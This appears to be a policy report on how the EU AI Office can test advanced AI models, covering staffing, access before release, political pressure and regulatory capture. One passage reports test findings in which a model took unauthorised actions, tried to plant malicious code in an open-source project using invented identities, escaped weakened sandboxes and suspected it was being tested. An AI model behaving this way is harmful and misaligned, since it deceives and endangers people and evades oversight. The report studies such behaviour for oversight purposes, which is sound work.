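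A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the first lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which specialises in AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors add expertise in threat modelling, weapons and test engineering. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the fourth lot, where it will try to make models manipulate people.

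The consortium has three years and might start with a scenario in which someone with basic laboratory training tries to grow a dangerous virus. With the Office, it would identify the steps where that person would probably fail and decide how much help from a model would be too much. It would then build tests for those steps and run them on advanced models. SecureBio will adapt existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, compare models with human experts, and build software that makes the tests easier to repeat (SecureBio, 2026).

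The budget limits how much testing the contractors can do. If the Commission divided the money equally among six three-year lots, each would receive about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. That would pay for five specialists costing €100,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Even the least thorough audit that Brundage and colleagues describe could use up most of a lot's yearly budget. The tender can pay for methods and some test results, but not for regular in-depth tests of every advanced model.

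### The same specialists on several sides

SecureBio, which will supply some of the Commission's biological tests, had already won a contract for such evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SecureBio can use what it learns in one project to improve the other. But if it overlooks a way in which a model could help an attacker, the Commission and CAISI may both overlook it too.

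Specialists who also work for the companies create a more serious problem, because the Commission must consider those contracts when it judges their independence. Suppose only six organisations can test properly for biological dangers, and four of them have worked for a provider in the past year. If the Commission rejects those four, only two remain, and they may be busy. If it accepts them, it may have to use testers who hope for more business from the companies they are examining.

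A contractor that designs tests for the Commission learns what the Commission is looking for, and could later help a provider prepare for the same questions, perhaps without meaning to. The Commission could reduce this risk by having its own employees write some of the questions and keeping those from the contractor. It could also forbid the contractor to test models for providers for the same danger during the contract, though it would probably have to compensate the contractor for the lost business.

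These measures all need some expertise inside the Office. A regulator with no biologist on staff can't write the secret questions, and would struggle to judge whether a contractor's earlier work for a provider had affected the contractor's conclusions.

### Scaling up from aircraft and medical devices

Stein and colleagues also used their case studies to estimate how many people a public authority would need. They divided the number of relevant staff at the American authority by the industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the revenue of the US generative AI industry in 2024. In aviation, 1,822 staff is 28.92 for every $1 billion of revenue. Multiplying by 25 gives 723 staff, which they present as a range of 600 to 900.

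| Regime | Staff at the US authority | Staff implied for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft certification | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues based their forecast of hundreds of public employees on oversight regimes in the industries most like AI, but they call the figures rough first approximations.

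The nuclear figure shows how rough these estimates are. The authority has only 40 people for this work, but dividing by the industry's small revenue produces an estimate of more than 1,000. Medical device regulation has 30 times as many staff, yet its estimate is about a tenth as large. The estimates therefore depend as much on an industry's revenue as on how much work it takes to check.

The estimates also grow automatically with the AI industry. The table uses round figures for revenue to show how quickly.

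| Revenue of the AI industry | Staff on the aviation ratio | Staff on the medical device ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 723 | 100–200 |
| $50 billion | 1,446 | 200–400 |
| $100 billion | 2,892 | 400–800 |

Revenue can rise fourfold without any increase in the number of models to test. If ten companies each release two advanced models per year, the authority has 20 models to examine, whether the companies earn $25 billion or $100 billion. More customers could make a missed danger more harmful, which is a reason for more careful tests, but a test of whether a model can design a weapon takes the same work however many people subscribe. The ratio also fails for a company that gives its model away, because the model may earn nothing and still be dangerous. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the AI industry need not match the demand for audits.

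Their appendix contains a more useful estimate, based on the tasks involved in examining one new model or a significant update. These are the figures for the next one to three years, counted from early 2024, if the risks turn out to be high:

| Task | People needed for one month |
|---|---|
| Experts try to obtain dangerous help from the model | 10–100 |
| Tests of what the model can do, and tends to do, with added tools | 10–100 |
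| Studies of how people use the model | 10–100 |
| Studies of its wider effects on society | 10–100 |
| Judging the results | 3–20 |
| Coordination | 2–5 |
| **Total** | **45–425** |

Simple benchmarks and documentation would add a little more. For 20 models a year, the total is 900 to 8,500 months of work, or about 75 to 710 full-time staff. The real range is probably narrower, because it's unlikely that all four kinds of test would need the fewest people, or that all four would need the most. Even 75 people would be twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit, so the Office can't do all this work itself for every model. It could run fewer kinds of test, choose fewer models, or leave much of the work to contractors and providers.

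### The smallest team that can judge other people's tests

Judging takes far fewer people than testing. If each model took three to 20 people one month, 20 models a year would need the equivalent of five to 33 full-time employees. But companies don't space their releases evenly. If three models arrived in the same month, the Office would need nine to 60 people at once, or have to delay some results.

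A minimum team for the AI Office might have 16 members:

- Eight risk specialists, two for each of the four risks that the Code always requires signatories to assess
- Four machine-learning engineers
- Two people for secure computing and the protection of test questions
- Two people to manage cases and deal with contractors and providers

This is an illustration based on the tasks above, and a regulator with more models to supervise would need more people. Two specialists per risk are the minimum because one may leave, fall ill or have a conflict of interest. The engineers must be able to read the complete records of a test and repeat part of it. If a contractor reported that a model failed all 50 hacking tasks, for example, an engineer could rerun five with better tools. If the model then succeeded at two, the Office would know the contractor hadn't tried hard enough.

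The safety unit has about 36 people, which is enough to include such a team if the unit has the right mix of skills and enough time alongside its other duties. The team's 16 members could lose their technical insight if they only read other people's reports, as may have happened at the FAA, so they would need to run a few complete evaluations themselves each year.

The Commission can replace a contractor through another tender, but choosing the new contractor and checking its work requires staff who already understand the tests. If the Commission can offer permanent posts or higher pay to only a few technical staff, it should offer them to these staff first.

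## Getting access to a model and finishing before release

Even a skilled evaluation team needs access to the model, and its findings can change a release only if they come before it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several of the most advanced models early because their developers agreed. EU bodies waited five months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

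### How long a test takes, and how often models appear

Few figures exist on how long testers have had with a model before its release, so the closest evidence comes from legal time limits, estimates, and investigations with known dates. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes two American time limits. In a voluntary scheme planned under a presidential order of 2 June 2026, developers would give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. A bill introduced in November would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, with a possible 30 more. Investigations can take longer. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, AISI and Anthropic published a joint review on 23 October of an incident during a test in July.

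| Kind of check | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Actual case |
| Least thorough audit described by Brundage and colleagues | A few weeks | Estimate |
| Their next level of audit | Months | Estimate |
| US government access under the June order | Up to 30 days | Voluntary limit |
| NSA review under the November bill | 30 to 60 days | Proposed limit |
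| Joint review of the July incident | About three months from incident to publication | Actual case |

The gaps between Anthropic's autumn releases were shorter than most of these periods. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) dates Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported Mythos 5.2 on 10 November.

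| Anthropic model | Release in 2026 | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | April | – |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | About two months |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Under three months |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 days |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | By 10 November | At most 49 days |

The list leaves out other models, such as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, so some of the real gaps were shorter.

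Short gaps between releases don't rule out testing before release, because several teams can work at once. Three of these releases fell within the 70 days from 1 September to 10 November. At 30 days each, testing them would take a single team 90 days, so a second team would have to help. At 60 days each, it would take 180 days, enough work for three teams. Anthropic is only one of about ten developers at this level.

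The developer also decides how long to wait before releasing a finished model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had planned to release Mythos widely in February 2026 but delayed the wide release by four months to build safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). A company that can wait four months for its own reasons could also wait 60 days for a test, though it would be more reluctant if its competitors didn't have to.

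A test that starts only after release may produce results for a model that customers have already replaced. In the illustrative Article 92 case, the experts finish on day 137. If the scientific panel had sent an alert about Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, the results would have been ready in mid-January 2027, at least two months after Fable 5.2 came out.

### What a short or late test misses

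AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview included a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If its true success rate is 30 per cent and each attempt is independent, a team with time for only one attempt would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing no success. With three attempts, that chance is 34 per cent (0.7³), and with ten it is about 3 per cent. A hurried team could therefore easily report, wrongly, that the model can't carry out the attack.

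Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers decide by their own criteria when testing has gone far enough, and don't have to disclose that decision. An authority with full access to a model may therefore still not know whether the provider stopped testing because it had learned enough or because the release date had arrived.

A late test can still find a danger, but the provider can no longer change the safeguards before customers use the model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, gives an example of AISI's earlier involvement. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards that they tried to get round. The company changed its defences in response.

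AISI's later test of Mythos 5 was in July 2026, the month after the model's release, when selected American organisations already had it. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one run, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. The test did not reproduce normal use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards.

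Anthropic's own tests suggest that a developer can reduce this kind of behaviour considerably between versions. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Early warning is therefore useful, but an old test result is a poor guide to the next version. The newest figure may also understate the behaviour, because Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did.

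Testing before release also has a weakness, because the developer may still change the model afterwards. A brief second test of the released version would show whether the earlier findings still hold.

### Britain tests Mythos while the EU asks for it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. AISI published its assessment about a week after the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. AISI found that the model was a significant advance over earlier ones but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

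Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and the agency had not been able to test the model.

The AI Office could not demand access because its powers would not start until August. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, said another obstacle was that Anthropic had not released the model on the EU market. The EU's guidelines may provide a way around this, because they also treat a company's internal use of a model as a release on the EU market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

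Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos. OpenAI was meanwhile sharing its own specialised cyber model with the AI Office. According to Schaefer, the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic may have wanted only the best testers, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI.

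The Commission replied that it would secure access, if necessary, once its powers began (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Its officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In early June Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access.

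### Washington suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public that same month. Three days later, by the same account, the US government ordered both Fable 5 and Mythos offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Kumari instead writes that the government imposed export controls over national security concerns, which forced Anthropic to suspend access.

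The two accounts are compatible if the jailbreak was the reason and export controls were the legal means. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that the government barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This ban might explain why the company had to shut down the service everywhere, since it can't easily check each user's nationality, even inside the United States. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 returned to general use, but only approved American organisations regained Mythos 5.

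The suspension showed that the US government can cut off European users of an American model within days, without consulting anyone in Europe. Such an order could also weaken the AI Office's right to test. If the order stops a provider from selling a model in the EU, the model may not be on the EU market, and Article 92 probably doesn't apply. If the order allows sales but forbids the provider to share the model's weights with foreign officials, the provider must break either American or European law. No such conflict has yet reached a court.

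ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the preview, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The June controls may explain part of the difference, although neither side has said so.

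### Britain misses Mythos 5.1

Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it on 1 September. The Financial Times, as relayed by The Next Web, called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and reported that comparable American organisations did get access.

The company's stated reason was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). In its launch announcement, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The restriction doesn't fully explain the decision, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations and still let AISI test it, as Ticong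 points out.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and stressed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1 but wrote that it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with AISI's early test of Astra, unless the American review had finished by then. Kelly reports that the request also affected the models the two companies released on 22 September.

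Britain lost early access only briefly. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Still, a foreign government had suspended Britain's access without any change in British law, and could do so again.

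### AISI and the AI Office compared

AISI's advantage was that developers trusted it. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, according to The Decoder, though only three of them before public launch. It could start as soon as a developer agreed, without writing a formal decision or consulting a board. But it could not compel access when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer. Fable has the same underlying model, but its safeguards block much of the cyber work that AISI would want to test.

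The AI Office has had a legal remedy since August. If Fable 5.1 was on sale in the EU, the Office could arguably have used Article 92 to demand the underlying model without Fable's safeguards, even though Mythos 5.1 was available only in the United States. No one has tested whether the law treats the two versions as one model.

In practice the Office works more slowly. Virkkunen told reporters that its first step is always a request for information, according to ECO. In early November, around the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests. It also has fewer evaluators than AISI, so it would probably take longer even once it had access to the model. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams could prepare their tests while a model was still in training, but either the companies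 would have to agree or the EU would need a new law.

### Would a private auditor have been earlier?

A private auditor under contract would probably have received Mythos well before ENISA did. The provider could have scheduled the audit as part of the release, with confidentiality and access agreed in advance. Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, at the same stage as AISI. But AISI already had early access in April, so an auditor would not have received the model much sooner than AISI did.

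For Mythos 5.1, the auditor's nationality might have mattered more than whether it was public or private. An American firm could have tested the model while AISI waited, but a British firm might well have faced the same obstacle. No contract would have overridden the June export controls, and a ban covering all foreign nationals could have forced even an American firm to remove some of its staff from the work.

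A legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't guarantee a test before release either. Illinois will require one audit a year, not tied to any release. A company audited in January could release five models before its next audit, and the auditor might first see the riskiest one 11 months after its release. To get results in time, a law would have to require a test before each major release and set a minimum testing period, because a provider that controls the schedule can hand over the model a few days before launch.

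### Bills for compulsory testing by the state

After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the British campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for compulsory independent tests. The most detailed proposals for a government to run such tests come from the United States.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from the bill becoming law to set up a programme for testing the most advanced systems. According to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, which could include code, model weights and training data. Developers that didn't comply could not deploy their systems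 and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, a figure given in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The programme would also offer classified tests, which suit the department because it runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. In September 2026, its sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Business Standard reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that a separate Senate group was discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks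 had stalled by the end of the month.

The newest proposal is the NSA review, part of the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantial modification. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government.

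If the NSA doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway. This protects companies from an endless review, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined, most likely when several arrived together. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by funding enough evaluators for the busiest months, or by letting the agency focus on the most dangerous abilities when it is short of time.

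Anthropic has drafted its own bill, under which private evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). To stop a release, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause a near-term disaster that kills or badly hurts over 50 people or causes losses above $1 billion. This would be difficult to prove in time without a thorough test before release.

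Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is four short of the 60 votes most laws need there, and President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Even supporters of outside checks disagree about who should perform them. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wants strong requirements for third-party evaluation (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). If the present Congress does not pass the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the American AI Security Act before it ends in January, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

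## Political pressure and regulatory capture

Skilled testers with full access to a model can still produce a biased result. A government may pressure them because it fears a trade dispute or wants its own companies to succeed. The companies being tested may also win the testers over to their point of view, which is called regulatory capture. These problems need separate remedies because an authority can be free of political control and still be too close to the industry.

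### The AI Office inside the Commission

The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 within its digital policy department, which answers to Virkkunen, rather than as a separate agency. The Office investigates, but the Commission imposes the fines, as Christoph points out. Important decisions normally go before all 27 commissioners, including those responsible for trade and industry.

The Office also has the task of promoting AI in Europe. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that 72 of the Office's 145 staff belong to the compliance and safety teams. The other 73 belong to four teams whose work includes supporting European AI research and companies. AP described the start of enforcement as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with investment. An American provider can therefore call a strict test protectionist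 even if it is fair, and a European provider may hope for a more lenient one.

Politicians can also influence the Office through its funding, since its planned enforcement posts depend on the 2027 budget, which the member states and Parliament have to approve.

### American threats over digital fines

There is no public evidence that foreign pressure has changed a decision under the AI Act. The closest evidence comes from fines under other EU laws that the Commission also enforces against some of the same companies.

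On a Friday in August 2025, the European Commission told Google to expect a decision on Monday, 1 September, in its four-year investigation of the company's advertising business. *Google’s adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had the decision suspended hours before the announcement. A US justice department official had also suggested a delay, but the staff of the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, had refused. *Google Adtech Fine on Hold as EU Awaits Lower US Car Duties* (Insurance Journal, 2025) cites three people with knowledge of the matter who linked the delay to the EU's wait for Washington to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5 to 15 per cent. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine on 5 September.

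The next case, against Google, took much longer. The Commission opened proceedings in March 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Two years later, the decision was about 12 months past the law's benchmark, according to industry groups cited in PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess*. Handelsblatt reported that the Commission had planned a fine in the billions for March 2026 and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had personally stopped it. According to heise online's *Halt of Google fine?*, 34 organisations protested in an open letter, and the European Parliament called for decisions without political considerations.

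The Commission denied on 7 May that anyone had blocked the case against Google for political reasons (Report's *ЕК отвергает политический аспект в деле против Google, но решение затягивается* (2026)). In July Handelsblatt reported a further delay, citing senior EU officials who said von der Leyen did not want to provoke President Trump during a NATO summit (dts Nachrichtenagentur's *EU verschiebt Google-Strafe aus Rücksicht auf Trump* (2026)).

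On 23 July, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions on app developers (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The total was about 0.22 per cent of the worldwide turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Sofokleous10's *Το ευρωπαϊκό πρόστιμο 890 εκατ. ευρώ στη Google απειλεί με «θύελλα»* (2026). The legal maximum is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

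The next day, Trump promised an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows retaliatory tariffs for unfair practices, and wrote that the EU would "pay a very big price" (Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026)). He had apparently not opened it by late November, when a campaigner in Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to do so.

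On 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods, citing excess manufacturing capacity. According to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, the rate could rise to 20 per cent if Washington finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The proposal gives Washington another way to put pressure on the EU, even though the stated reason is unrelated to technology fines.

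### Did the pressure work?

The 2025 delay is well documented but short. The evidence for 2026 is weaker because it rests on unnamed officials and the Commission disputes it. If Handelsblatt was right, the pressure caused a delay of about four months.

It is harder to say whether pressure also reduced the fine. 24 Chasa's *Брюксел променя подхода си за регулиране на големите технологични компании*, citing Politico, gives two explanations for the smaller fines of recent years. Kay Jebelli of Chamber of Progress, an industry group, thinks the Commission wants to attract less attention, particularly from the Trump administration. Law professor Alexandre de Streel says the Digital Markets Act is meant to change companies' behaviour, not to maximise fines. In July, for example, the Commission ordered Google to share search data with competitors, which could matter more to Google than €890 million.

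The reported delay in the spring didn't earn much goodwill either. By May, Washington wanted to raise car tariffs to 25 per cent, according to HuffPost's *Decenas de organizaciones exigen a Von der Leyen que multe a Google*.

Trump's threat did not stop the AI Office from sending its first requests for information a month later. But these requests are much less provocative than a fine or an order to withdraw a model. Before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and campaigners had urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. That period runs until early February 2027. The Commission may also want to avoid a quarrel because it is interested in a global AI agreement, a plan mentioned in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

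Delay does more damage to a model evaluation than to a competition case. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 within 70 days, so after a four-month delay the Office might be testing a model that customers no longer use. Political delay would also be harder to detect. Google knew when to expect its fine in 2025, so journalists could report that it hadn't come. An Article 92 evaluation needs no public announcement, so if commissioners prevented one, journalists would have no missed date to report.

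A statutory agency outside the Commission would offer some protection. The EU already has a precedent in EASA, which certifies aircraft itself. The European Medicines Agency has less power, since it recommends medicines and the Commission formally approves them. EU case law limits how much discretion legislators can give an agency, so the Commission might have to keep the power to fine. The agency could still choose which models to test and publish the results, so a trade commissioner who delayed a fine could not hold back the findings.

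Legal independence doesn't guarantee strong enforcement. Europe's national data protection authorities are independent of their governments, yet critics say some of them apply the law inconsistently and have too few resources, as Christoph notes.

### New names and new priorities in London and Washington

Governments can also change what their testers look for. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

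In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center still tests American models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it must also defend their makers against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. When it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it also measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

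Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and both institutes kept much of their technical work. But ministers could make these changes without passing a law, and a government can quickly drop a test for bias from its programme unless a statute requires it.

### China's political tests

China tests AI services on a large scale before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules require these companies to uphold "core socialist values".

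The company first tests its own model or hires an outside firm to do so. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, which range from incitement to overthrow the government to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It also sets numerical pass marks:

| Questions in the test | Minimum number | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable answers |
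| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The questions in the last row cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. Officials then ask the model their own questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of these concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

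These figures show that a state can test hundreds of services before release if the tests are standardised and fairly cheap. Dangerous capabilities take far more work to measure, so the figures don't show that a state could test for them at the same scale. The Chinese tests also have a clear pass mark, which Western evaluations often lack. But a government can use a clear pass mark to enforce censorship as easily as safety, so a law that creates compulsory tests should define which harms count and let companies challenge the criteria in court.

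### What capture is, and how to prove it

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose that a weaker test saves ten AI providers €45 million each per year, and that the added risk costs each of the EU's 450 million residents one euro. The total gains and losses are equal, but each provider has good reason to pay lobbyists, while hardly any resident would write a letter to avoid losing one euro.

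Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and stricter where railways carried goods short distances and so competed directly with trucks.

Companies may also welcome regulation that hurts their competitors. An audit costing $1 million is trivial for a provider with billions in revenue but could be a serious burden for a start-up. A large provider's support for compulsory audits is therefore poor evidence that the audits would be strict.

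Daniel Carpenter, who also wrote the studies of FDA deadlines, and the historian David Moss thought that scholars had become too quick to diagnose capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they asked anyone claiming capture to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Blaming capture for the 737 MAX, as the House committee did, requires the same proof.

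Suppose the AI Office drops a test for harmful manipulation after providers complain. This looks like capture, but the test might have been unreliable. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the test was useful, for example by citing the Office's own scientists, and that the complaints changed the decision. If the Office publishes neither the test nor its reasons, outsiders can't prove capture and the Office can't easily refute the charge.

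### How providers could influence government testers

Staff often move between governments and AI companies. AISI and the AI Office have both hired people from the industry. The Office's new recruits can stay for at most six years, and many of the best jobs for them afterwards will be at the companies they have tested.

Research on other fields shows that the prospect of a job in industry can affect officials' decisions, but not always in the same direction. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had mostly been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because tough cases showed their skills. An AI evaluator might likewise impress a future employer by finding a serious fault in its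 model.

Cooling-off periods reduce the temptation but make recruitment harder, because an engineer may turn down a government job that bars them from working for any provider for a year after they leave. The authority could keep paying former staff their salaries during that year. If five evaluators earning $120,000, the highest salary in the AI Office's job advertisements, left each year, this would cost $600,000 a year.

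Testers also depend on the provider for access and explanations. AISI needs developers' goodwill to get models early, so it has a reason to avoid offending them, although there is no public evidence that it has softened a report. The AI Office can demand access but may still need the provider's engineers to explain an odd result. An industry levy would create less dependence if the law set the amount, but FDA user fees show that companies may expect faster decisions in return.

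The most subtle influence comes from shared ideas about which risks matter. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls it "cultural capture" when regulators adopt an industry's views because they identify with its members, admire them or spend time with them. Evaluators in government, companies and non-profit organisations often read the same papers and have worked together, so they may come to see a danger as unimportant because nobody in their circle studies it.

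Evaluators who worry mainly about engineered viruses may test for them very strictly but neglect discrimination or fraud. A wider range of advisers can help. In November 2026, for example, the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair from a civil liberties organisation and one from an AI company, according to Uuk.

### Private auditors and the experiment in Gujarat

Private auditors also move to and from jobs at AI companies, rely on the companies' explanations and share their ideas about risk. They depend on the companies for income as well. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. Private auditors have the advantage that a trade commissioner can't postpone their reports, but a government can threaten their accreditation or public contracts,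 and it usually decides whether a bad report leads to a penalty.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator.

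They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In the control group of 240, factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
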